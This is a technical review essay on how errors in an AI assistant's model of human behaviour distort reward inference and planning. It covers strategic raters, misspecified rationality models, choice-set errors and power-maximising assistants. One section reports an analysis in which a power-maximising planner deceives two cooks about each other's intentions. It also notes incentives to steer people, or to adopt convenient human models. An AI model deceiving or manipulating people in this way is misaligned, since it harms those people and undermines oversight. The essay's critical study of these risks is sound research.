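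A similar conflict arises when several people train one model and disagree about what it should do. Suppose two raters repeatedly compare answers A and B, and the model learns to prefer whichever they choose more often on average. One rater picks A 60% of the time and the other picks it 30%, so A averages 45% and B wins. If the first rater exaggerates and always picks A, A's average rises to 65% and it wins. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by misrepresenting their preferences, whatever the others do. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) notes that standard training on human comparisons fails this test when raters' choices are noisy. If raters always pick the answer they prefer, they cannot exaggerate, and the method approaches a strategyproof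 voting rule. These results show that raters could gain by exaggerating, but don't measure how often they try.

### What people believe about the assistant

Milli and Dragan's reasoning can continue, with the person adapting to an assistant that expects teaching, the assistant adapting to that, and so on. If this process reaches policies that are best responses to each other, they form an equilibrium. The best solution to an assistance game is an equilibrium, and it can rely on an arbitrary code. Suppose someone who wants tea or coffee first needs a cup, and two cupboards are equally convenient. The person and the assistant do best if the person goes left for tea and right for coffee, because the assistant then knows the drink immediately. If the person doesn't know the code and picks a cupboard at random, the assistant will be certain which drink they want but wrong half the time.

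Real people may not know what policy an assistant follows, and they don't always learn it from experience. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, gave people a choice between taking two boxes and taking only the second. The first always held $1. The second supposedly held $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. In one of their studies, over 40% of people took only the second box when they wrongly thought an AI had made the prediction, compared with 15% when a random device had filled the box.

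Those who took one box may have treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. By that reasoning, taking one box pays more on average only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average, which is too low for this reasoning to justify giving up the dollar, and the estimates of those who took one box didn't differ significantly from the estimates of those who took both. An assistant that knew what people believed about it could still predict their choices badly if it assumed they always responded in the best way.

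In another study, people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each. For one group, the supposed AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so anyone who took one box got nothing and saw that the prediction was wrong. Even so, 31% took one box in the last round.

Reactions to AI also vary between populations. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States in games where players can cooperate or exploit each other. Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while people in Japan treated both alike.

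In their work on assistants that preserve human power, Heitzig and Potham model how people adapt to what the assistant has already done. For example, if it has twice put away a pan that someone still needed, the model might predict that the person will keep the next one within reach. This approach avoids the equilibrium assumption that people respond optimally to the assistant's policy, which they can't observe.

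Under the equilibrium assumption, the planner needs the human policy before it can choose its own, but the human policy depends on that choice. If people react only to the assistant's past behaviour, this circularity disappears, because the planner can fix the rule for their reactions first and then find its best response. Developers can also estimate this rule from records of what people did after different kinds of help. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes people adapting this way over repeated sessions with a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. They experimented, watched how it responded and adjusted their approach.

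This works only if the state includes enough of the assistant's past, and even then the rule for people's reactions can be wrong. People also react to things they have heard or assumed. Cen and colleagues' participants changed how they used the like button after reading a short description of the algorithm, before it had recommended any songs. A model based only on the assistant's past behaviour would not have predicted that change.

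## How errors in the human model become errors about goals

People differ from a standard human model because they have habits, change their tastes and behave strategically. An assistant uses its human model to infer the reward function that best explains a person's actions, so it tends to mistake the effects of anything the model leaves out for part of the person's goal. The resulting error can range from none to inferring the exact opposite of the true goal, and theorists have worked out some of the conditions that determine how large it is.

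### Every goal fits every action

Without assumptions about people, no amount of observed behaviour is enough to learn both their goals and their irrationality. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R paired with a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. Even an observer who knows the policy π = p(R) perfectly cannot recover R, because every possible R is consistent with a planner that ignores R and always produces π.

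Even opposite goals can explain the same action:

- The person opens the tea cupboard because they want tea and choose the best action.
- The person opens the tea cupboard because they want to avoid tea and choose the worst action.

For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then does what p would do. Then, for any reward function R, −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R.

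The second explanation is about as simple as the first, though most of us would reject it as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes each pair, and reversing two signs adds almost nothing to a program. Some absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to follow π, or that they want, for its own sake, to do whatever they are doing at each moment. A believable explanation is probably much longer, because it would have to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what the person will pay for chocolate, and how strongly for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it.

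Reward inference has a milder ambiguity even with perfectly rational people. Someone who walks to the kitchen may want tea or a glass of water, but we could find out by watching them in a house where the tea and the tap are in different rooms. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a theorem that if the environments differ enough, the inferred reward function will work in new ones even if the data don't determine it completely. More environments don't help us choose between the two tea explanations, because both predict the same behaviour in every environment. We may also not know what the person believes, since someone who opens an empty cupboard may think the tea is there. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis to an agent's model of the world and examines which actions remain possible given what we can't know about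 that model.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else has made a mistake. The observer can't learn them from observation alone, so a designer has to put them in.

Another reply is to look for evidence beyond behaviour. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand, Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. Her call makes sense if she wants money and judges her chances from the cards. It makes equal sense if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Someone who could see how she reached her decision could check whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but with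 a real person this requires knowing what the signals in the brain stand for. Asking Alice doesn't avoid the theorem, because her answer is also behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the human model from data in a separate step, but met significant practical difficulties. Most work instead assumes a human model, usually the Boltzmann one.

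### The short-sighted walker

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much that assumption harms inference about a person's goals. They simulated people with systematic planning biases, such as being short-sighted, being too optimistic, or overestimating their control over chance. Each bias changed one part of the Bellman update, the standard equation that computes the value of a situation from the values of those that can follow it. The researchers then calculated exactly what an observer should believe about the person's reward function after watching them, and scored that belief by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the true reward function.

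One of their test worlds is a 5 × 5 grid of slippery ice. It has two cells with rewards, each worth between 0 and 4, and holes that carry a 10-point penalty. Suppose the top reward is worth 4 but the walker has to go round a hole to reach it, while the bottom reward is closer. A rational, far-sighted walker makes the detour whether the bottom reward is worth 0 or 1, so their route doesn't show which. A walker who plans only five steps ahead goes to the bottom reward if it is worth anything, so a single walk shows whether it is.

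This works only if the observer knows that the walker is short-sighted. A simpler version of the example, without the slipping and the distances, shows what happens otherwise. Each of the two rewards is worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gives 25 equally likely combinations. The true rewards are 4 at the top and 1 at the bottom. The walker can see only the bottom reward and goes there.

| Observer's human model | Probability of the true combination |
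|---|---|
| Before watching | 4% |
| Short-sighted (correct) | 5% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.4% |
| Boltzmann, β = 10 | less than 1 in 100 trillion |

An observer with the correct model rules out only the five combinations in which the bottom reward is worthless. An observer with the Boltzmann model treats the walk as a choice between the two rewards, so it concludes that the bottom one is probably at least as good as the other. Both Boltzmann observers would have done better if they had not seen the walk.

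Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of random decision problems. Every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some setting at which an irrational person, if modelled correctly, revealed more about their goals than a rational one. But treating biased people as Boltzmann-rational hurt inference more than the differences between biases did, and it could leave an observer worse off than keeping the initial belief.

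They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible reward functions. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four led to much the same behaviour. The observer scored 1.383, where lower is better and guessing among the four gives ln 4 ≈ 1.386. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the score fell to 0.69, about as good as narrowing the four candidates down to two. Short-sighted drivers were easier to tell apart because those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake.

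An observer may not need to know the bias exactly. In many cases, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than the Boltzmann model. The same was true of a model that used one kind of short-sightedness in place of another, confusing a fixed planning horizon with a steep discount on later rewards. However, each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have several at once. The test is also hard to run on real people, because nobody knows their true reward functions, which are needed to score the answers.

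### When a small error stays small

No human model will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one leads an AI to infer nearly correct goals. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report one discouraging result and one encouraging result on this question. They measure error in the human model by the KL divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, and error in the goal by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters, θ* and θ̃.

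The discouraging theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any set of recorded actions and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose policy is as close to the model as you like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred goal is more than half the largest possible. For example, suppose a person with goal θ picks a number between 0 and 1, and does better with high numbers if θ is near 1 and low numbers if it is near 0. The person's θ is near 0, but they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around one high number. The interval is so narrow that their policy is almost identical on average to the assumed model's. If the only recorded action falls inside the interval, the observer concludes that θ is near 1.

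To build this person, Hong and colleagues had to place the quirks exactly where the recorded actions were, and they doubt that it would happen by chance. Their encouraging theorem rules such cases out by assuming that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of θ. Roughly, if raising θ has begun to make an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Then

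$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where π* is the person's policy, π̃ is the human model, and c measures how strongly concave the log-probabilities are. The average is over the states the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error. The assumption can fail in ordinary tasks, though. In a 3 × 3 grid, they describe a case where going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

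Even where the assumption holds, the bound may be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues show that if the person discounts future rewards by γ* per step and the model assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discounts of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to about 133. The PPO builder that predicted Minecraft players worse than a uniform guess scored only about 12 on a closely related scale.

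Their experiments are more reassuring than the bound. In grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the human model improved, with no sudden jumps. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity, and trained a clone on the recordings to serve as the "true" person. As they moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards the clone, the inferred landing site became more accurate. But the improved models were mixtures that contained the clone itself, and designers have no such exact model of a real person.

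Another experiment used "demonstrators that are learning", but these were policies stopped partway through training, so they did not change while the observer watched. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier work on inferring rewards from suboptimal people also assumes a fixed policy.

### What "robust" promises

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the human model do no harm at all. Let f be the human model, which gives a policy for each reward function, and let g be the rule that real people follow. With unlimited data, an observer who trusts f settles on a reward function R_h that satisfies

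$$f(R_h) = g(R^*),$$

where R* is the true one. They call f robust to misspecification with g if every such R_h is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. (They also require that f and g differ, that f works when it is correct, and that people never do anything f treats as impossible.) "Equivalent" can mean that both reward functions have the same best policies, or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

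| Human model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if people sometimes take every action and take the best one most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

Maximum causal entropy is the version of the Boltzmann model that uses "soft" values. The optimal model allows for no mistakes because it treats every action a person takes as one of the best available.

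The Boltzmann model tolerates some human mistakes, but fewer kinds than it seems to. Suppose someone can fetch a bowl from the near cupboard (worth 1.0 to them), the far cupboard (0.8) or the garage (0). They choose the near cupboard 50% of the time, the far cupboard 20%, and the garage 30%, because they like the walk past the garden. The walk has nothing to do with getting a bowl, so it counts as a bias here. An observer using the Boltzmann model with β = 5 correctly infers that the near cupboard is best, but puts the garage only 0.10 below it and the far cupboard 0.18 below. If the near cupboard is locked, an assistant that relies on these estimates will go to the garage instead of the far cupboard.

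The condition must also hold in every state, with "best" judged by the true consequences and the true discount. The short-sighted walker breaks it, as does anyone who, out of habit, goes to the wrong cupboard most of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard models is robust, even in the weaker sense, to errors about the discount or about how the world responds to actions. They find the result about the discount surprising, since researchers often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily.

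A small error in the discount can matter because of a transformation called potential shaping. Take any reward function and any number Φ(s) for each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Entering a state with a high Φ now earns a bonus, and staying in it or leaving costs something. Over time these additions cancel out, apart from a constant that depends on the starting state, so a person with either reward function behaves the same way. The cancellation depends on using the same γ throughout. If the observer inferred the reward with a discount of γ₁ and the assistant later plans with the correct discount γ₂, the additions come to

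$$-\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\sum_{t} \gamma_2^{t}\,\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

Suppose the discounts are 0.99 and 0.98, and Φ is 1,000 in the living room and 0 elsewhere. Each step in the living room then earns a spurious 10 points, before discounting, which could easily outweigh everything the person cares about. The observer can't use the person's behaviour to rule out this reward function, because under the discount the observer assumed, it fits that behaviour exactly as well as the sensible one.

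In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount would give nearly correct policies, but left the question open. They returned to it in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which measures the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one. This distance runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. They call a human model ε-robust if the inferred reward function always lies within ε of the true one. They conclude that very mild misspecification of the human model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

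They also criticise Hong and colleagues for using squared distance to compare reward functions. Doubling a reward function changes no decision, but the result can be far from the original by this measure, while a tiny reward function and its exact opposite are close together. They also say that Hong and colleagues leave their concavity assumption mostly unexamined and assume that the data identify a single reward function, which is rarely true.

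Much of the disagreement comes from how many reward functions the observer has to consider. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the observer infers only one number, such as the position of a landing pad, so it cannot infer a spurious bonus in the living room. Skalse and Abate's main results place no restriction on the reward function, but they note that restrictions can help. For example, a wrong discount does no harm if only one kind of move ever earns a reward. An observer that prefers simple reward functions would also avoid a Φ of 1,000 unless the data favoured it. The optimistic results are therefore a better guide for an assistant that chooses among a few goals written down by a designer, and the pessimistic ones for an assistant that learns its reward function with a large neural network.

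The inferred reward function doesn't show whether the assumed model of the person was correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that even if people don't follow the assumed model, the method still returns a well-defined reward function, though it may not be their own.

### Options the person never considered

To use the Boltzmann formula, a designer has to say what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper, larger packet in dull packaging. An assistant that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

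Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors by how the assumed options overlap with the real ones and by whether the real options include the best one. They simulated 24 cases of each kind in grid worlds where a person demonstrates a route to a goal past patches of lava. Regret is how much worse the assistant does than it would have with the right set of options.

| Options the assistant assumes | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
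|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The first two rows are mirror images because swapping the real set and the assumed one reverses the sign of the regret if the person would choose the same route from either set. Freedman and colleagues prove that when both orders are equally likely, the average regret is zero, so an assistant gains from the error as often as it loses.

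In the last row, the regret reached 24.7 in the worst case, but such cases were rare, and the median regret was zero in every row. To show how high regret can arise, Freedman and colleagues describe a person who could choose between only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the slightly better one. The assistant didn't know about the other bad route and assumed that several shorter, safer ones were available. The chosen route was the worst of the routes it considered, so it concluded the opposite of the truth, that the person wanted long walks through lava.

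Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers assume too many options rather than too few, because the chosen option is then less likely to be the worst on the list. This is sensible protection against the lava case, but assuming too many options causes the peanut error. They drew most of their option sets at random, so the averages don't show which error is more common with real people. The one realistic bias they tried was also harmful. When the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal", the regret was 0.67.

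### Keeping several human models in play

An assistant doesn't have to commit to one human model. It can hold a joint belief about the person's goal θ and about which model m describes them, and update both after each action:

$$P(\theta, m \mid a_1, \dots, a_t) \;\propto\; P(\theta, m)\,\prod_{k=1}^{t} P_m(a_k \mid s_k, \theta).$$

An assistant could consider two models of the person who reaches for the kettle. The first gives a reach a probability of 0.8 if the person wants tea and 0.3 if they want coffee. The second, a habit model, gives it 0.55 either way. If the assistant starts with even odds on the models and on the drinks, a reach raises the probability of tea to (0.8 + 0.55)/2.2 ≈ 0.61, compared with 0.73 under the first model alone. Fetching a tin of tea helps only if this probability is above two-thirds, so the assistant now waits, which is right if the person is acting from habit.

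The reach doesn't change the odds between the two models, because both predict it equally well overall. But if the person reaches for the kettle one morning and then makes coffee, the odds of habit go up by a factor of 0.55/0.3 ≈ 1.8. Until then, the assistant's caution comes entirely from the even odds it started with, which are a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

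*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) presents an assistant that infers a person's goals and biases together during a single task. It only gives advice of the form "have you considered this?" In its human model, the person first picks an action by the Boltzmann formula, using values that their biases may distort, then switches to the suggested action with a probability that rises with how much better it looks to them. To plan, the assistant runs a tree search that draws a new combination of goal and bias for each simulation, so it can also account for the benefit of advice that would reveal the person's goal and biases.

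In one test, simulated people planned a day trip by choosing among 100 sights. About half had an anchoring bias and refused to consider adding anything more than 500 metres from their current route. After 11 interactions, the assistant that inferred whether someone had this bias did better than versions that assumed everyone or nobody had it. In another test, people managed the stock of three products and tended to over- or underestimate demand. They earned 124 points alone and 186 with advice. An automated system that knew their true reward function earned 188.

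Advice has to suit the person as well as the task. In *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Dieckow and Murena (2026) give an example with two decisions. Going right twice earns 1, going right and then left loses 1, and going left at the start leads to a safe 0.5. Left alone, an inexperienced user goes left and gets 0.5. Suppose they accept each suggestion with probability α, and otherwise go left at first and choose at random later. If the assistant always suggests going right, they earn

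$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2} + \alpha^2$$

on average. This is less than 0.5 whenever α is between 0 and 0.5. At α = 0.25, for example, it is about 0.44, because the assistant sometimes persuades them to take the first step of a plan and then fails to persuade them to finish it.

Dieckow and Murena's assistant is not told how often the user accepts suggestions or what the user does otherwise, so it estimates both. In a simulated navigation task where users accepted at most 30% of suggestions, it did as well as an assistant given an exact model of the user. In a separate test, performance dropped most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept.

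Both methods assume that some combination in the assistant's set describes the person. If none does, more evidence only moves the assistant's belief towards whichever combination predicts best. For example, suppose an assistant considers two Boltzmann models, with β = 5 and β = 1, while watching the baker who always goes to the far cupboard out of habit. After ten trips, it gives odds of about 134 to 1 that the baker is making soup and a 94% probability to the model with β = 5, so it mistakes the habit for fairly reliable pursuit of soup. If the set also includes a model of someone who always goes to the same cupboard, whichever it is, the probability of soup falls to about 52%.

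De Peuter and Kaski saw a version of this in the day trip test. Their assistant could track only a limited sample of possible reward functions, and none matched the simulated person's exactly. Late in the task, the assistant had little uncertainty left about the reward function, but its estimate was still far from the true one. The simulated people followed the same human model that the assistant used, so the test did not cover what happens when that model is wrong.

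Dieckow and Murena tested their assistant on a user who acted at random, a behavior its user model didn't cover. It did about as well as an assistant that always suggested the best action for the task. This is a mild test, because a random user has no consistent quirk that the assistant could mistake for a preference.

An assistant can sometimes detect that none of the models in its set fits the person. Freedman and colleagues recommend falling back on a safe default if the person does something to which the model gives zero probability. A Boltzmann model gives every action some probability, so the assistant would have to watch for behaviour that every model in its set finds unlikely. This check would eventually detect the baker, because even the best model gives ten identical trips a probability of about 4%, and twenty a probability of 0.2%. But it might never detect the kettle habit, because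 an assistant without a habit model can still predict how often the person reaches.

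## What planning does with a wrong human model

If an assistant only forecasts behaviour, an error in its human model matters only as often as people reach the situations where the model is wrong. A planner influences which situations people reach. It compares many possible actions and takes the one with the best predicted result. An action's predicted result may be high because the action is good, or because the model overestimates how well the person will act next. A wider search finds more actions of both kinds.

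A planner tends to overestimate the plan it chooses even when the model's errors average zero. Suppose ten ways of helping all have zero value, and the model misjudges each independently by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The forecast for a randomly picked option is too high half the time. But the planner picks the option with the highest forecast, which is too high unless all ten errors are negative, and that happens once in 1,024 cases. So the planner nearly always expects a value of 1 and gets 0. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It is milder when the plans differ a lot in real value, because those differences then outweigh the errors.

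A wrong human model can cause planning errors even if the assistant never works out what anyone wants, so the theorems on inferred rewards don't cover this problem. The clearest case is Heitzig and Potham's planner, which is designed to avoid guessing goals but still needs a detailed human model.

### Power instead of goals

Their assistant tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach many different goals. It doesn't guess which goal a person has, because preferences change and behaviour doesn't identify them. A goal is a set of states, such as being in the kitchen with a cup of tea. V(s, g) is the probability that the person reaches goal g from state s, discounted for delay. Their power, in bits, is

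$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_g V(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

Someone who can choose any of eight goals and reach it with certainty has 3 bits of power. Setting ζ above 1 favours reliability. At ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes counts as 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, counts as 0 bits. With several people, the planner gives most weight to those with the least power. At the recommended settings, nothing it does for someone who already has 1 bit can make up for taking away another person's last choice between two options.

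V depends on what the person would do if they had goal g. In a first phase, the planner therefore simulates, for each person and each possible goal, someone who learns by trial and error to reach that goal, and who chooses according to

$$\pi_H(a \mid s, g) = \nu\,\pi_0(a \mid s, g) + (1-\nu)\,\pi_\beta(a \mid s, g).$$

With probability ν, the simulated person acts from habit, following a default policy π₀ that also reflects social norms. Otherwise they follow π_β, the Boltzmann formula. For example, someone with β = 5 might go to the better, near cupboard 73% of the time without habit. If habit sent them to the far one on 30% of trips, they would go to the near one only 51% of the time. The share of habitual actions stays fixed, although habits in Collins's experiments seemed to grow with repetition.

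Heitzig and Potham calculate the action values in the Boltzmann formula by assuming that the simulated person expects the assistant to do the worst thing it hasn't promised to avoid. They don't defend this assumption as realistic. It gives the assistant a reason to make promises, for instance by labelling its buttons, since people can then use the buttons to get what they want. Part of the human model is therefore wrong on purpose, and a more accurate model might remove a behaviour the designers want. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham instead take the human model as given. They prove a similar result about promises for a perfectly rational person who thinks the assistant might do anything it hasn't ruled out.

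In the second phase, the planner freezes the simulated people's policies and trains the assistant by reinforcement learning, with the people's power as the reward. It repeatedly draws goals at random, lets the frozen policies act, and estimates how likely the simulated people are to reach each goal. No real person takes part in either phase, so a wrong ν, π₀ or β stays wrong unless someone corrects it.

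Heitzig and Potham tested the method in a small gridworld where a locked door separates a person from the cell they want to reach. The assistant treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

The person was simulated too, by a program that had learned short paths to each cell with the help of a bonus for moving closer, and that sometimes moved at random. An open door also helps almost anyone, whether they walk by habit, by planning or partly at random. The experiment therefore hardly tests what happens when the human model is wrong, although it does show that the planner can find a useful sequence of actions without knowing the goal.

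### A menu with too many options

The human model matters more when the assistant decides how many options to offer. Suppose it can give someone a menu of k options, each of which fulfils a different goal. The right option is worth 1 to the person and the others 0, so a Boltzmann-rational person picks the right one with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}.$$

This is the same for each of the k goals, so the person's power is

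$$W(k) = \log_2\big(k\,p^{\zeta}\big) = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 p.$$

A longer menu raises the first term and lowers the second. W is highest where its derivative is zero, which requires 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1). Solving for k gives

$$k^* = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

With ζ = 2 and an assumed β of 3, the best number of options, k*, is e³ − 1 ≈ 19.1, so the planner offers 19. If the person's true β is 2, k* is e² − 1 ≈ 6.4, and six options give slightly more power than seven. The table gives the power for each combination.

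| Options | β | Chance of picking the right one | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 3 (assumed) | 20.09/38.09 = 53% | 4.25 − 1.85 = 2.40 |
| 19 | 2 (true) | 7.39/25.39 = 29% | 4.25 − 3.56 = 0.69 |
| 6 | 3 (assumed) | 20.09/25.09 = 80% | 2.58 − 0.64 = 1.94 |
| 6 | 2 (true) | 7.39/12.39 = 60% | 2.58 − 1.49 = 1.09 |

The planner estimates the person's power at 2.40 bits, but it is actually 0.69, and six options would have given them 1.09. If the planner had only been forecasting how well people do with an existing menu of six, the same wrong β would have made it overestimate their power by 0.85 bits. Because it chooses the menu, it selects one where the overestimate is 1.71 bits, about twice as large.

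Underestimating β causes about as much loss as overestimating it. If the planner assumes β = 2 and the true value is 3, it offers six options, and the person has 1.94 bits instead of a possible 2.40. Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low for reward inference, but that doesn't reduce the loss here. It does make the planner underestimate the person's power rather than overestimate it.

Watching which options people choose would not reveal either mistake. If people are equally likely to want each of the 19 things, they choose every option equally often, whatever their β. To tell the two values of β apart, the assistant would have to know what someone wanted, which this planner doesn't know, or see a sign that the person chose the wrong option, such as returning to the menu. A designer could also measure β separately, as Ghosal and colleagues did.

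Heitzig and Potham recognise that an action may only seem to increase people's power, either because the model is wrong or because the measure leaves out something important. This is one reason why they don't have the assistant always take the highest-scoring action. It follows a Boltzmann rule of its own, with a parameter β_A that sets how strongly it favours higher scores:

$$\pi_A(a) \propto 2^{\beta_A Q_A(a)}.$$

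The softer rule helps only a little in the menu example. Suppose Q_A is the person's power when the menu appears, β_A = 5, and the assistant must choose between offering 6 and 19 options. If it wrongly assumes β = 3, it offers 19 about 83% of the time. With the right β, it would still offer 19, the worse choice, about 20% of the time. The softer rule limits how much the assistant relies on an error, but the assistant still treats its human model as correct.

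### What the planner gains by changing people

The planner can also raise its score by changing the people it models. β may vary with the situation, and Heitzig and Potham note that this gives the assistant an incentive to move people into situations where β is higher. With a menu of six, a person has 1.09 bits where β is 2 and 1.94 where it is 3. That incentive is welcome if the assistant responds by finding someone a quiet room. But the planner has only estimates of β, and the highest of many estimates is especially likely to be too high. If people happen to choose well in the few recordings made late at night, the assistant has an incentive to postpone decisions until late at night.

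The assistant may also gain by giving people false beliefs about each other. Suppose two cooks want the same stove, and each can push ahead or give way. In Heitzig and Potham's example, each succeeds with probability 3/4 if both give way, and with probability 1/6 if both push ahead. If only one gives way, that cook succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other is certain to succeed. Rational cooks with correct beliefs about each other end up with one pushing ahead and the other giving way. But if the assistant convinces each that the other will push ahead, both give way.

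With ζ = 2 and the simplest version of the score, the planner adds up 1/V² over the two cooks and tries to keep the total low. The honest arrangement gives 1 + 9 = 10 and the deception gives about 3.6, so the planner deceives the cooks. Heitzig and Potham say that the better result might justify this. But the calculation assumes that people give way when threatened. If both cooks stand firm, the total is 72, far worse than honesty. This is a realistic worry, since Treiman and colleagues' participants gave up money rather than accept unfair offers.

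Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the human model predicts. The penalty would discourage the assistant from deceiving people about each other if the model were right, but if the model were wrong, the assistant would gain by making people's beliefs match the model's mistakes.

The benefit of a seemingly cautious incentive, such as one to ask for confirmation, can depend on why people make errors. In one example in Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper, people give the wrong command 10% of the time, and the assistant asks them to confirm once before acting. If the errors are independent slips, two in a row are rare, and the assistant eventually does the wrong thing in only about 1.2% of cases. But if people have misread a label, they will confirm their mistake, and the assistant will still be wrong 10% of the time.

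Some decisions depend on very small probabilities. Heitzig and Potham consider whether the assistant should give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. If the assistant is far-sighted and the person has many other goals within reach, the assistant hands over the pill only if the chance that the person takes it at each step is below about one in a million. If staying awake is better by 1 unit of value, a Boltzmann model with β = 14 puts that chance at 0.8 in a million, just below the threshold, and one with β = 12 puts it at 6 in a million, well above it. Nobody could estimate β from ordinary behaviour precisely enough to rely on that difference. Whether the assistant leaves its own pause button working also depends on how often it expects people to press it.

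Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate human models, and so "wishful thinking", particularly about the share of habit, the default policy, β and people's beliefs about others. The danger is greatest if the process that improves the plan can also adjust the human model. In the menu example, raising the assumed β from 2 to 3 adds 1.31 bits to the best score the planner calculates it can reach, although nothing has changed for the person. In 2026, they repeated the warning and extended it to the choice of possible goals and the model's level of detail. They call for independent attempts to make the approach fail and for tests with real people.

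### Other methods that skip reward inference

The human-power planner is one of several methods based on empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions influence what happens next. The classical version is the most information that a sequence of actions can carry about the state that follows. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) uses it to train assistants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) measures the influence people have when they behave as they do now. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to coding assistants. None of these methods infers a reward function, but each still makes some assumptions about people.

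| Method | What it drops | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Heitzig and Potham | The person's actual goal | A policy for every possible goal, including habits, β and beliefs about others |
| Du and colleagues | The set of goals and the person's policy | Which moves the person can make, and that more reachable outcomes are better |
| Myers and colleagues | Reward inference and an explicit human model | The person's current behaviour as the measure of their influence, and Boltzmann choice in the proof |
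| Ellis and colleagues | Rewards and human feedback | A language model's estimate of what the person would write, and that they would accept it |

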